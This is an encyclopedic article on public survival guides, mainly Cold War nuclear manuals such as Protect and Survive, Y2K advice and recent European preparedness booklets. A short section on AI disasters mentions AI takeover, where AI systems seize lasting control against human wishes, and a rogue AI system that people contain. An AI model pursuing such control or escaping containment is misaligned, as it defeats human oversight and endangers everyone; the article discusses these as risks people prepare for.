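# Public survival guides for nuclear war, advanced AI and other technological catastrophes

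## What survival guides are and what they are meant to prevent

A survival guide is a set of published instructions on what members of the public can do to stay alive in a catastrophe. Governments have issued guides for nuclear attack and other dangers since the 1950s, and private authors have written their own. Some of the newest cover disasters that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. The advice is often simple, such as going indoors, storing water or keeping a battery radio. Whether it helps depends on how the catastrophe kills and whether people follow the advice.

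### Who writes the guides, and how they differ from official plans

Governments at every level write survival guides. Guam Homeland Security's *Rad/Nuc, WMD and HazMat Preparedness* is a short nuclear guide for residents of the US Pacific territory. It warns of blast, heat and radiation, and advises people to get inside, stay inside and stay tuned. It adds that outside the area of blast damage, fallout, the radioactive dust from the explosion, often takes more than 15 minutes to come down, which leaves time to reach a building. British official advice tends to start with more ordinary emergencies. The UK government's *Campaign resources* promote a national website on preparing for floods, fires and power cuts. *Prepare your home for emergencies* (2025), from Renfrewshire Council, a Scottish local authority, centres on a list of supplies for at least three days.

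Research laboratories supply calculations behind the nuclear advice and sometimes write the advice itself. Draft slides from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California include the instruction to go to a building with adequate protection if one can be reached within 15 minutes.

Private authors and online communities have also written about preparing for AI disasters. Norman (2026), in *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, posted a checklist on a forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited means. *On prepping personal households for AI doom scenarios*, on the related forum LessWrong, is closer to a call for ideas than to a finished guide. The *Singularity Survival Guide* is ordinary safety advice apart from some preparation for social instability, so it doesn't qualify as an AI survival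 guide despite its title. It is for people who want to live until the "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence would far outstrip human intelligence, and car and pedestrian accidents head its list of risks. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of the guide conceded that nothing in it relates to the singularity itself.

Plans for officials differ from survival guides, though both often cover the same event. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates disaster response in the United States, wrote *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021) for the people who assign tasks to police, hospitals and utilities. FEMA's *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation* (2022) is for readers such as emergency managers, fire services and medical planners. A planner who follows it has to decide which badly sheltered people to move first,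 which road to use, and which radiation readings to base these decisions on. The much shorter advice for households is to go to a basement or the middle of a large building, stay there for 12 to 24 hours, and listen to the radio.

Households still have a large part, because much of what determines who survives will happen before any outside rescuers arrive. FEMA tells planners to assume no significant federal help on the scene for the first 24 to 72 hours, and the most dangerous fallout comes down within the first few hours.

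### Civil defence, and advice for one danger or for all

Civil defence means measures other than fighting that protect civilians from attack, including warnings, shelters and advice. The Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950 (U.S. Congress, 1951), which became law in January 1951, defined it as everything done to limit the effects of an attack on civilians, deal with the immediate emergency and restore vital utilities. This included stockpiles, shelter building, evacuation, fire-fighting and the control of panic. One of the many powers the Act gave the new civil defence administrator was to spread suitable information to the public "by all appropriate means".

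A survival guide is one instrument of civil defence among many. *Civil Defence in International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a summary by the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists the 15 tasks that a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions recognises as civil defence, in war or in "other disasters". They include warning, evacuation, decontamination and the emergency disposal of the dead. Advice to households is not listed by name, but it would presumably fit under warning or under the last item, complementary activities. If a country with sirens, public shelters and trained wardens loses fewer people in an attack, that is evidence for the whole system and not necessarily for the guide.

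Most guides mix all-hazards advice, which applies to every emergency, with hazard-specific advice, which applies to only one. Storing water, food and a radio is all-hazards advice, while staying indoors after nuclear fallout is hazard-specific. The LessWrong post on *prepping personal households* uses a tornado safe room as its example of a hazard-specific measure. The case for the all-hazards approach comes from official planning. FEMA points out that floods, wildfires and chemical spills may all force a town to evacuate people and open shelters, and that these general tasks stay the same even when the emergencies differ in speed and size. One base plan can cover them, with annexes for the specific demands of an earthquake, a pandemic or a radiological incident.

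This reasoning applies less clearly to households. Two weeks of water will help a family stay indoors, but they also need to know whether to stay, because the right action in one emergency can be fatal in another. After a nuclear explosion, the same street may face both fallout, which is a reason to stay inside, and fire, which is a reason to leave. FEMA's rule for that case is to deal with the more immediate threat, so people should leave a burning building even where radiation outside is dangerous.

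### How a nuclear explosion kills

Nuclear weapons kill through blast, heat and radiation, either at once or within weeks. FEMA's standard planning case is a 10-kiloton weapon (with the energy of 10,000 tons of TNT) that explodes at ground level in a modern city, and the distances that follow assume that case. The effects of a weapon with ten times the energy reach roughly twice as far.

Blast is a wave of compressed air. Engineers measure it as overpressure, the air pressure above normal, which determines the damage to buildings and shelters. Within about half a mile of the explosion, few buildings remain standing and very few people survive, except perhaps some in subway tunnels or deep garages. Between half a mile and a mile, most wood-frame houses are destroyed, but reinforced concrete tends to stand. From one to about three miles, the typical damage is broken windows. Falling structures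 and flying glass will probably injure more people than the pressure itself. Beyond a few miles, the wave takes about five seconds per mile, so a person who sees the flash may have time to get away from the window.

The flash brings heat that burns skin facing the fireball, up to a few miles away, and ignites flammable materials. Broken gas lines and ruptured fuel tanks then feed more fires. FEMA acknowledges that nobody understands such fires in modern cities well, but it considers a full firestorm unlikely in an American city.

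A nuclear weapon emits a burst of radiation within the first minute after detonation, which causes few casualties beyond about a mile. If the fireball touches the ground, fallout follows. The rising cloud draws up thousands of tons of dirt, and radioactive material condenses on it. The resulting particles, often the size of sand or table salt, fall over the next hours, and the worst of them usually land within tens of miles downwind. They emit gamma rays, which travel hundreds of feet through air, so people outdoors receive most of their dose from the ground around them and very little from what they breathe in. Fallout loses most of its radiation within days, so the standard advice is to shelter for a day or so rather than for months.

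An explosion high enough to keep the fireball off the ground spreads blast and heat over a larger area and leaves little or no local fallout. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki exploded this way, so following fallout advice would have saved few people in either city. Because the value of such advice depends on the height of the explosion, it is hard to say in general whether "nuclear survival advice" works.

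The usual measure of shelter against fallout is the protection factor, the radiation dose outdoors divided by the dose inside a given shelter:

protection factor = dose outdoors ÷ dose inside

A person who would receive 8 gray (a unit of absorbed radiation) in the open would receive 0.8 gray in a shelter with a protection factor of 10. FEMA treats doses above 8 gray as lethal and doses below 1 gray as too low to cause acute injury. It considers a shelter adequate if its protection factor is at least 10. Basements and the centres of large buildings generally meet this standard, but cars do not, and wood-frame houses without a basement usually do not. According to LLNL, many American homes lack adequate protection.

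A high protection factor indicates good protection only against fallout. It depends on the mass and distance between the people and the fallout particles, so a building can shield its occupants well even if its windows are broken. A well-shielded basement can still catch fire. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study for the US Congress published online by Atomic Archive, says that piling earth against a home's basement windows and on the floor above can add substantially to protection against radiation, but at best slightly to protection against blast.

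### Global catastrophe, existential risk and AI

A global catastrophe kills or harms a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for instance through a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. American law makes nearly the same distinction. Under provisions that Congress passed in 2022, the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale, and limits existential risk to extinction. Its examples of threats in one class or the other include nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroid impacts and dangers from emerging technologies. A single 10-kiloton explosion would be terrible for the city it hit, but it belongs in neither class.

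Guides that cover AI are mostly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Not every writer on preparedness defines the term. Norman instead refers to AI that "dramatically upends the world as we know it", and mentions explosive economic growth, automated robot factories and novel weapons. AGI is a level of ability, and the disaster that worries many of these writers most is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes. *What you can do about AI 2027* accompanies a story of the near future by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one of the story's two endings, humanity loses control in 2027 and is extinct by 2030. The group presented this as plausible, but not as its central forecast; its members' median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2032.

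AI could also do great harm without taking over. Norman lists a pandemic far worse than COVID-19 that someone starts with AI's help, cyberattacks on infrastructure, a rogue system that people eventually contain, riots, and wars over the technology. In most of these cases, the immediate danger to a household is a familiar one, such as disease or a long power cut, so existing advice may apply. Norman thinks personal preparation could do little in a takeover that ends in extinction and would be unnecessary if life went on much as before. He sees a use for it only in the "messy middle" between these extremes.

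### The lives-saved product

Disputes about survival guides easily run together the size of the danger, the quality of the advice and the habits of the public. A small sum keeps them apart. It is a piece of bookkeeping, not a formula from the civil defence literature, and it applies to a catastrophe that has actually happened:

lives saved = N × a × r

N is the number of people whose survival depends on some action, such as sheltering. The guide raises the share of them who take that action by a, and taking it lowers their chance of dying by r.

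In a hypothetical case, dangerous fallout lands on 1,000,000 people. A guide raises the share who take shelter by 10 percentage points, and sheltering lowers a person's risk of death by 50 percentage points. The guide would then save 1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 50,000 lives.

The product is zero if any term is zero. A guide saves no one if nobody follows it or if the action it recommends makes no difference. The product can also be negative, for example if a guide keeps people in a building they should have left because of fire. The term a counts only people who acted because of the guide, so it excludes anyone whom a phone alert after the explosion would have sent indoors anyway.

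Estimates of N, r and a rely on different kinds of evidence. N comes from maps of fallout and population. *Building Protection Against External Ionizing Fallout Radiation* estimates that fallout from one explosion could injure or kill tens to hundreds of thousands of people. Physical tests and shielding calculations provide evidence about r. Surveys, trials and people's behavior in real emergencies and false alarms provide evidence about a, and the emergencies and false alarms occasionally provide evidence about r as well. The guides themselves show which action was recommended, but not whether anyone took it. Political history matters mainly for a, since people who think a government's advice is propaganda are unlikely to follow it. There are no past cases of AI takeover, so both N and r have to come from argument.

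The weakest of these numbers, at least for nuclear guides, is probably a. The historian Alex Wellerstein reports in *The Challenges and Opportunities of Civil Defense Messaging Today* that there are good indications that what civilians do after an explosion will greatly affect the number of preventable casualties. But the studies behind such casualty estimates assume that most people will comply with instructions, so they in effect estimate N and r but assume the value of a. His own group's research suggests that almost none of the advice has reached the people it is for. He adds that American officials issued most Cold War advice after almost no research into whether it would work.

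The product measures lives saved, and saving many lives is a different aim from preventing extinction. Saving the 50,000 people in the example would be an enormous gain for their region, but humanity would have survived without them. A refuge is a place stocked and isolated so that a group could outlive a global catastrophe and rebuild. One that held a few hundred people would add very little to the total, but if everyone outside it died, those few hundred would be the only humans left. Estimating whether so small a group could recover requires models of extinction.

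## What Cold War manuals told households to do

In 1950 the American government told people to throw themselves flat when an atomic bomb exploded, then come out to help within a few hours. By 1961 it wanted them to be ready to stay indoors for two weeks. British advice changed in the same way and focused more on the household, even specifying what to put in each dustbin. The manuals are good evidence of what officials assumed, but not of whether anyone followed the advice or whether it would have helped.

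### Advice for one atomic bomb

The National Security Resources Board, a planning office under the US president, published *Survival Under Atomic Attack* in 1950, and the city of Boston reprinted it for residents in February 1951. The Board assumed that a single bomb like those used on Japan would explode in the air over a city without warning. It told readers that about 90% of people within half a mile of the centre would die, as would about half of those between half a mile and one mile, 15% of those between 1 and 1.5 miles, and 2 to 3% of those between 1.5 and 2 miles. For people spread evenly over the two-mile circle, these rates imply about one death in five.

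Most of the advice follows from the Board's view that blast and heat would do most of the harm. It explained that more than half of all wounds come from being thrown about or hit by flying objects. It therefore told people with one second's warning to drop flat, against a cellar wall if possible, and bury their faces in their arms. Farther out, even cotton cloth would often stop the heat flash, so it advised people working outdoors to wear long sleeves and a hat. *Duck and Cover*, the government's 1951–52 film for schoolchildren, turned this into a drill in which a cartoon turtle withdraws into his shell and children drop under desks or against walls when they see the flash. The drill relies on the delay between flash and blast, so it makes sense only at a distance from the explosion.

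The Board treated fallout as an exception because it expected explosions high in the air, which do the most damage. It told readers they could go out to fight fires a few minutes after such an explosion. After one on the ground or under water, they should stay indoors for at least an hour, perhaps three or four. The Board thought of fallout mainly as dirt that a closed car would keep off and a shower would remove. It paid little attention to gamma rays from particles lying outside, which deliver most of the dose. Some of its reassurance also went beyond the evidence. It wrote that the Japanese survivors were "not riddled with cancer", but long-term studies later found raised rates of leukaemia and other cancers among them.

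On bigger bombs, the Board warned against "loose talk of imaginary weapons" a hundred or a thousand times as powerful. Its argument was that the range of blast damage grows only with the cube root of the energy:

new range = old range × ∛(new energy ÷ old energy)

Doubling a bomb's power would thus extend heavy damage from 2 miles to about 2.5, and a bomb 100 times as powerful would cause heavy damage about 4.6 times as far away. These figures are correct, but area grows with the square of the range, so the bomb 100 times as powerful would wreck more than 20 times as much ground. In November 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen device about 500 times as powerful as the Board's standard bomb.

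### How fallout changed the advice

The early advice for surviving bigger bombs was to leave town. In the American leaflet *Six Steps to Survival*, a steady siren blast of three to five minutes meant evacuation in most target areas. Evacuees needed a safe area nearby and enough time to reach it. According to the congressional study on Atomic Archive, they could no longer count on either, because fallout could contaminate large areas that nobody could predict and long-range missiles left too little time to start an evacuation when radar detected an attack.

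The Department of Defense's *Ten for Survival* (1959), a booklet that accompanied a television series, told readers that distance protects against heat and blast but not against fallout. A month later, the Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization wrote in a booklet on family shelters that blast, heat and the first burst of radiation could kill millions of people near the explosions. Fallout could threaten everybody else, it said, but most of those people could be saved.

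The Department of Defense's *Fallout Protection* (1961) takes as its standard case a five-megaton bomb exploding at ground level, with 250 times the energy of the bomb in the 1950 booklet. Such a bomb would destroy most buildings two miles away, leave sturdy ones intact at ten miles, and shatter many windows at 50. Fallout would begin after half an hour at five miles, after nearly an hour at twenty, and after four to six hours at a hundred. The Department acknowledged that no practical programme could avoid "large-scale loss of life". For people beyond the blast, it offered designs for family shelters that cost about $150 or less in materials and cut the danger from fallout at least 100-fold. FEMA now considers a tenfold reduction, or a protection factor of 10, adequate.

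The 1950 and 1961 booklets give such different advice partly because they assume explosions at different heights. Two weeks in a basement would be mostly unnecessary after a high explosion, but the Board's few hours indoors would be dangerously short after one at ground level. A household can't know in advance which height the attacker will choose.

Although *Fallout Protection* contains several designs for family shelters, the Department preferred group ones. A group would be more likely to include someone who knew first aid, its members could share the risk of going outside, and its shelter could also take in people caught away from home. But a national survey was expected to find only about 50 million shelter spaces in existing buildings, for a population of more than 180 million, and many of those spaces were in city centres that blast might destroy. Private shelters, which Americans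 were arguing about fiercely that year, therefore remained part of the plan.

By the time of the Department of Defense's *In Time of Emergency* (1968), most communities had some public shelters, and the handbook's first instruction was to find the nearest one. It told people without one to prepare their basement, and people without a basement to improvise a shelter. According to the handbook, 4 inches of concrete give the same shielding as 6 inches of sand, 7 of earth, 14 of books or 18 of wood. One design for a house with no basement uses heavy doors leaned against an outside wall, with 12 to 18 inches of earth on top. Covering an ordinary-sized door takes roughly 0.7 to 1 tonne of soil, which nobody could shovel in the five to fifteen minutes of warning the Department expected in some places. A family far downwind might have several more hours before the fallout arrived.

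The 1968 handbook also covers floods, hurricanes, tornadoes, winter storms and earthquakes. In an early version of the all-hazards argument, the Department told readers that anyone prepared for nuclear attack was also prepared for most peacetime disasters. This is less plausible for shelter than for supplies, because the basement corner that best protects against fallout is a bad place to be in a flood.

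### British advice before *Protect and Survive*

In 1938 the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for civil defence, sent households a booklet on air raids that told them to prepare a refuge room, largely as protection against gas. A wartime handbook from the Ministry of Home Security said that the civil defence services alone could not protect people, who would also have to take their own precautions. The later nuclear booklets kept the refuge room, but as protection against fallout instead of gas.

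The online history *Protect and Survive – Creating the Campaign* traces the forerunners of *Protect and Survive*, the best-known British booklet. A 1952 pamphlet still dealt with respirators and incendiary bombs, and a franker one on the hydrogen bomb followed in 1957. The direct predecessor was the Home Office's *Advising the Householder on Protection against Nuclear Attack*, published in 1963 and reissued by a museum press in 2008. It covers the effects of the bomb, shelter building, supplies, warning signals and first aid. According to the bookseller Blackwell's, it also describes an outdoor fallout shelter.

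The 1963 handbook was officially a training text for the police, fire and civil defence workers who would pass on the advice. According to Hansard (1963), the record of Parliament, the Home Secretary told MPs that anyone could buy it for ninepence, but that householders need not start whitewashing their windows yet. One MP asked whether the public should practise bricking up windows and filling bookcases with earth in four minutes, and received the answer "No, Sir."

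The British government was counting on much more than four minutes of warning. Harvey Dixon and Kendall Moll, who studied the British system for the Pentagon, reported in *Civil Defense in the United Kingdom* (1964) that officials expected intelligence to give them several hours or days. The government could therefore hold back its detailed household advice until a crisis, as an earlier Home Secretary had told Parliament (Hansard, 1961). American planners had largely abandoned evacuation because they assumed they would not have that much warning. Dixon and Moll found no sign that either country had analysed how much warning to expect, although the value of the advice depends heavily on it, since a family could thicken its walls in three days but not in four minutes.

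Dixon and Moll also wrote that the British government had little success in urging householders to build private shelters during the Second World War, and that most of the shelter capacity came from public efforts. Householders needed more pressure than local authorities or businesses did, even when the state paid the full cost. This is some of the best early evidence on *a*, the extra share of people who act because of a guide, and it suggests that *a* is low when a guide asks families to build something.

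### *Protect and Survive*, step by step

In 1975 the Home Office's emergency planners judged the 1963 handbook "misleading, difficult to follow, and outmoded in its presentation", according to *Creating the Campaign*. They commissioned 20 short films, matching radio broadcasts and a supporting booklet. The Home Office had printed *Protect and Survive* (1980) by 1976, but the first run was only about 2,000 copies, for local authorities and chiefs of police. It went on sale to the public in May 1980 for 50 pence, and an outcry followed.

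The first instruction was to stay at home. The Home Office warned that people who moved to another district would get no help there with food or housing, unless they had relatives or a place of their own to go to. It added that their local authority might need their empty house for others.

The household then chooses a fallout room as far as possible from the roof and outside walls, in the cellar if there is one. It blocks the windows and thickens the outside walls and the floor above with bricks, timber, boxes of earth, books or furniture. In this room it builds an inner refuge for the first two days and nights, when the radiation is most dangerous. The refuge can be a lean-to made of doors from other rooms, which rest at a slope against an inner wall and are kept from slipping by a length of wood fixed to the floor. Bags or boxes of earth, sand, books or clothing cover the slope, and heavier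 boxes partly close the ends. A large table or the cupboard under the stairs can serve instead. The Home Office did not specify how thick any of these layers should be, so a family following the booklet could not tell when it had piled up enough.

Supplies have to last fourteen days. Each person needs two pints of drinking water a day, or three and a half gallons in all, and ideally the same again for washing. With the washing water, a family of four needs 28 gallons, about 127 litres. The other essentials are food that people can eat cold, a portable radio with spare batteries, a tin opener and crockery, and warm clothing. A longer list adds items such as toys, a mechanical clock and a notebook for messages. Since there would be no water for flushing, buckets lined with polythene bags serve as lavatories. Two dustbins just outside the room hold the waste, one for the sealed bags and the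 other for food remains and rubbish.

The family also prepares the rest of the house against fire. It coats the windows with diluted, light-coloured paint to reflect the heat, takes down net curtains, clears paper out of the attic and puts buckets of water on each floor.

A siren that rises and falls means an attack is coming. The adults send the children to the fallout room, turn off the gas and electricity, draw the curtains and follow them. Anyone who can't get home within a couple of minutes takes cover in the nearest building or lies in a ditch. After the explosion, the household has a short time to put out small fires, top up the water and, if time allows, help neighbours. Three loud bangs or whistles in quick succession then warn of fallout, and everyone goes into the inner refuge for at least 48 hours. Later trips outside the house may have to last only a few minutes, and people over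 thirty should make them where possible. The Home Office gave no reason for the age limit, but it was probably the one given in the American booklet of 1961, that radiation might harm the children younger people go on to have.

If someone dies, the family moves the body to another room, covers it as securely as possible and attaches a label identifying it. They then wait for radio instructions. If none arrive within five days, they bury the body temporarily as soon as it is safe to go out, and mark the spot. None of the American booklets includes instructions for dealing with a body.

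The Home Office tested the campaign in December 1975 on local authority employees in five places, from Edinburgh to Tonbridge in Kent. The participants saw films, heard tapes, read the booklet and then answered questions about what they remembered. *Creating the Campaign* points out that nobody had to build a shelter. The tests could therefore show whether people understood and remembered the advice, but not whether a frightened family could carry it out. Later memories are poor evidence too, since some people recall the booklet coming through their letterbox, though the government never delivered it to households.

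### The manuals compared

| | *Survival Under Atomic Attack* (1950) | *Fallout Protection* (1961) | *In Time of Emergency* (1968) | *Protect and Survive* (1976, on sale 1980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Possibly none | No guaranteed time; missiles might arrive unannounced | Probably a crisis, then 5–15 minutes or up to an hour or more | Time to prepare in a crisis, then a couple of minutes |
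| Shelter | Basement or subway; a few minutes after an air burst, one to four hours after others | Group or family shelter, up to two weeks | Public shelter, then basement, then improvised; two days to two weeks | Inner refuge for 48 hours, fallout room for up to 14 days |
| Supplies | Torch, radio, first-aid kit, canned food; no quantities | Two weeks; a quart of fluid a day and 10,000 calories in all per adult | Two weeks; a quart of fluid a day and half the usual food | 14 days; two pints of water a day, twice that with washing |
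| Medical care | Bandages from underclothes; rescue of the injured | Five first-aid rules; relief for radiation sickness | A full chapter on first aid | A first-aid kit, with almost no instructions |
| Information | Radio and local teams with radiation meters | Radio and home radiation meters | Radio; no telephone calls for news | Radio, preferably with a spare |
| Neighbours | Fight fires, help the injured, spread no rumours | Join in cleaning up the district | Cooperate in public shelters; learn first aid | Help if there is time before fallout |
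| Afterwards | Wash; wait for officials to approve tap water | Remove fallout, save livestock and crops | Leave when officials say so; expect food from other areas | Normal activities after the all-clear |

As fallout became the main concern, manuals asked people to do less for their neighbours. The Board wanted people to go outside within minutes of an air burst to fight fires and help the injured. *Protect and Survive* tells them to stop helping others when the fallout warning sounds. This advice follows from the danger of fallout radiation, but it leaves an injured neighbour without help for at least two days.

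Medical advice varied more. In 1968 the Department of Defense gave step-by-step instructions for artificial respiration, bleeding, shock, fractures and burns, and recommended free training courses. It said no medicine would cure radiation sickness and suggested only ways to relieve it, such as aspirin, motion-sickness tablets and salty water. The Home Office warned that families might have to care for casualties for days without medical help, and told them to have a first-aid kit and listen to the radio.

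All the manuals rely on the radio, and *Protect and Survive* does so most heavily. In 1961 the Department of Defense suggested that shelters have a ratemeter, which shows the current strength of the radiation, and a dosimeter, which adds up the dose a person has received. With these and some training, a family could judge for itself when a short trip outside was safe. *Protect and Survive* lists no such instruments. It tells people to stay inside until they hear otherwise on the radio, and gives no rule for a family whose radio goes silent. It also tells them, without explanation, to keep the aerial pushed in, probably because a nuclear explosion's electrical pulse can damage equipment through a long aerial.

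### What the manuals left out

The household supplies listed in these booklets would last two weeks at most, and the booklets have little on what people would eat after that. In 1968 the Department of Defense assured readers that studies had found there would be enough food for the survivors, apart from temporary shortages until shipments arrived from elsewhere. This assumes there would be trucks, fuel, drivers and passable roads. *Fallout Protection* has more on recovery, including advice on farming. It explains that farmers could slaughter exposed animals for their muscle meat, but that people should avoid the liver and spleen unless they had nothing else, and that threshing and washing would make grain safer. Cresson Kearny's later *Nuclear War Survival Skills* covers food storage and home-made shelters in much more detail, but *Protect and Survive* has nothing on growing or finding food.

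The manuals also assume that much of government would still work. In 1961 the Department of Defense expected crews with fire hoses, street sweepers and bulldozers to start clearing fallout within the second week, if communities were well organised, though it also told readers that a nuclear war would shatter their world and their community. The Home Office wrote one sentence about the period after the all-clear, telling people that they "may resume normal activities". In private, its planners were less confident of normal services. They doubted that there would be any television after hostilities began, so they made no plans to broadcast on it.

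People without a suitable house got the least help. The Home Office told residents of tall blocks of flats to avoid the top two floors and arrange shelter with their landlord, neighbours, relatives or friends. It said bungalows give little protection and told their occupants to shelter with someone close by if they could, but it didn't ask households with cellars to take anyone in. *Protect and Survive* has no advice for people in caravans except to ask the local authority. Britain also had no programme like Switzerland's, which put shelters in new buildings. The American trench shelter required a garden, a shovel and someone strong enough to dig. The Board said in 1950 that its advice applied equally to old people and those confined to their homes, but it didn't explain how someone who couldn't manage stairs would get to the basement.

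## Household emergency advice from the millennium bug to 2026

In November 1999 the British government sent every home a booklet about the millennium bug, a fault in how computers stored dates. It had never sent *Protect and Survive* to every home. Over the next quarter of a century, governments moved from advice on single dangers towards one kit for any emergency. The kit's contents have hardly changed since 1999. They would help in many situations, but much less in the first minutes of an attack, when the right action depends on the weapon.

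### The millennium bug

Many computer programs recorded only the last two digits of the year, so in 2000 they might act as if it were 1900. Nobody knew exactly what would fail. Households could do nothing about a power company's computers, so most household advice was about getting by for a few days without electricity, water, shops or cash machines.

The booklet *Y2K and You*, from the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, gave American families background on the bug and suggestions. The Los Angeles Times' *Some Tips to Reduce Chance of Y2K-Related Problems* lists the council's tips. Households were advised to have at least three days of food and a gallon of water per person per day, as they might for a long holiday weekend. They were also advised to refill prescriptions when five to seven days' supply remained, keep the car's tank more than half full, and have torches, batteries,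 a radio and a first-aid kit. Government Executive's *The Millennium Spin* (1999) adds some extra cash to the list and sums up the official message as preparing for a winter storm. In the Los Angeles Times' *Braced for a Y2K Bug Bite*, a California fire department spokeswoman called the advice almost a mirror of what her department said about earthquakes.

Other advice differed mainly in how much preparation it recommended. New Zealand's Y2K Readiness Commission put a checklist in every letter box and suggested preparing for interruptions of up to three days, according to Scoop's *Y2K checklist arriving in all New Zealand letter boxes this week*. Utne Reader's *Individual Preparation for Y2K*, a private guide, borrowed food-storage advice from FEMA and recommended a surplus of two weeks to a month, plus a hand-cranked mill that could grind corn.

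British officials eventually gave nearly the opposite advice. *Move made to halt hoarding for 2000* (Arthur, 1998) reported that a newspaper had quoted Gwynneth Flower, the head of the government's awareness body Action 2000, as suggesting that people stock up on long-life milk, tinned food and biscuits. Action 2000 called the report misleading and said nobody needed to consider stockpiling. The worry was that shops might not cope if the whole country bought a fortnight's food in the last week of 1999. Robin Guenier, who led a rival body called Taskforce 2000, thought a little panic might be useful, but complained that changing the advice from one day to the next destroyed confidence.

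The British booklets that followed mostly offered reassurance. One covered video recorders, fax machines and home computers, and confirmed that lawn mowers were safe. Another, distributed with Sunday newspapers in June 1999, covered subjects such as petrol stations, travel and personal finance (Hansard, 1999). The Independent's *All homes to receive `don't panic' leaflet on 2000 bug* reported that ministers wanted the leaflet going to every household to warn against stockpiling food and banknotes. The UK Government's own review, *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), stated that panic behaviour such as stockpiling "would have been more damaging than any Bug problems".

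The American and British positions are closer than they look. A family that buys three days of extra food over several months has little effect on a supermarket's stock, but millions of families buying it all on 30 December would empty the shelves. Advice to store food is therefore better given early. New Zealand's commission seems to have understood this, since it said it was sending its checklist early so that people would prepare well before the end of December.

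Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about why. BBC News' *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago* lists failures such as bus ticket machines in Australia and some British credit card payments. British government departments had checked more than 300,000 critical systems beforehand, and the Ministry of Defence alone had spent about £150 million. Anthony Finkelstein, a professor of software systems engineering, compared those who took the credit to someone selling tiger repellent in north London, whose customers never meet a tiger. He objected that nobody had measured how often systems fail in normal times. Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering, thought a lot would have broken without the repairs, but most of the damage would have been minor and easy to fix.

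This dispute is about the repairs and has no bearing on the household advice. Almost nobody had to live on stored tins, whether the engineers averted a disaster or there was never going to be one. Americans who had followed the advice to store food and Britons who had followed the advice not to came through equally well. In the terms of the lives-saved product, N was close to zero, so we can't tell from the outcome whether people followed the advice or whether it would have protected them. No kit could have prevented what was probably the most serious British failure in the BBC's account, in which more than 150 pregnant women received incorrect results from tests for Down's syndrome.

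### Duct tape in 2003 and a nuclear video in 2022

American advice became more specific after the attacks of September 2001. On 7 February 2003 the government raised its terrorism alert to orange, the second-highest level. Three days later officials advised households to store three days of food and water, along with duct tape and plastic sheeting to seal a room against a chemical or biological attack. Hardware stores sold out of the tape and sheeting. Later that week Tom Ridge, the Secretary of Homeland Security, had to tell people not to start sealing their doors and windows.

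The advice made sense within narrow limits. Plastic over windows, doors and vents slows the entry of outside air, so if a toxic cloud passes in an hour or two, the people inside breathe less of it. But sealed rooms leak, and gas slowly builds up inside. Once the cloud has gone, the indoor air may be worse than the air outside, and the occupants need to open the windows or leave. Staying sealed in after that could harm them, as could using up the air in the room. FEMA later estimated that ten square feet of floor space per person would provide enough air for up to five hours at rest.

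The tape and plastic later appeared in general lists of emergency supplies. Workplace Options' *Personal Plans* reproduces official Irish advice, revised in 2021, on what to have ready for cuts in power, gas and water. The list includes duct tape and a sheet of plastic to seal windows. These might help with a broken pane, but the list does not explain why windows would need sealing or when to take the plastic down.

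In July 2022 New York City's emergency management department released a 90-second video about nuclear attack, with no shopping list. A presenter tells viewers that "the big one has hit" and gives the same three steps as Guam's guide: get inside, stay inside and stay tuned. Anyone who was outdoors should also remove and bag their outer clothes, then wash. This advice is based on calculations about fallout and is not presented as covering anything else.

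The department said the chance of such an attack was very low, but many people still asked why the city had chosen that moment. Mayor Eric Adams defended the video, saying it was better to be safe than sorry. The duct tape episode in 2003 had gone much the same way, although there was a raised alert at the time. People seem to treat specific advice as a forecast, so officials have a reason to keep it general even when they have a specific danger in mind.

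### The booklets of 2018 to 2026

Sweden's advice has been the frankest. In 2018 its civil contingencies agency posted *If Crisis or War Comes* to all 4.8 million households, the first such mailing in more than fifty years. A longer edition followed in November 2024. It asks people to be able to manage for at least a week. For a nuclear attack, it advises taking cover as in an air attack, preferably in a public shelter, and explains that radiation falls sharply after a couple of days.

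A European Union strategy from March 2025 asks people to store three days' worth of household supplies in case of war, a nuclear accident, a health crisis or a natural disaster (Realfonzo, 2025, *Everyone should have 72 hours worth of 'war supplies', EU warns citizens*). Several governments published guides in the autumn of 2026. Luxembourg launched its "Resilience Guide" on 9 October, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Government Launches ‘Resilience Guide’ for Crisis Situations* (2026).

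| | Supplies | Dangers named | How it reaches people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, November 2024 | At least a week | War, nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, terrorism, extreme weather | Posted to every household |
| EU strategy, March 2025 | 72 hours | War, nuclear accident, health crisis, natural disaster | A goal for member states, with no booklet of its own |
| Ireland, September 2026 | No number of days; 2–3 litres of drinking water a day | Storms, floods, cyberattacks, supply-chain disruption | Posted to about 2.2 million households |
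| Belgium, October 2026 | 72 hours; 3–10 litres of water a day | Crises in general; the word "war" does not appear | Sent to local authorities and provinces |
| Britain, October 2026 | Three days | Severe weather and wildfires in the launch notice | Website, partner organisations, social media and radio advertising |

The Brussels Times' *'Never panic, never be naive'* (2026) traces Belgium's figure of 72 hours to a European recommendation. Hadja Lahbib, the European commissioner who presented the strategy, called it an internationally recognised benchmark, according to Euronews' *Europe wants households ready for crises. But what if you can't prepare?* (2026). The figure dates back at least to the millennium bug and matches the longest wait for federal help that FEMA assumes. It probably reflects how long rescuers take to arrive more than how long any particular danger lasts.

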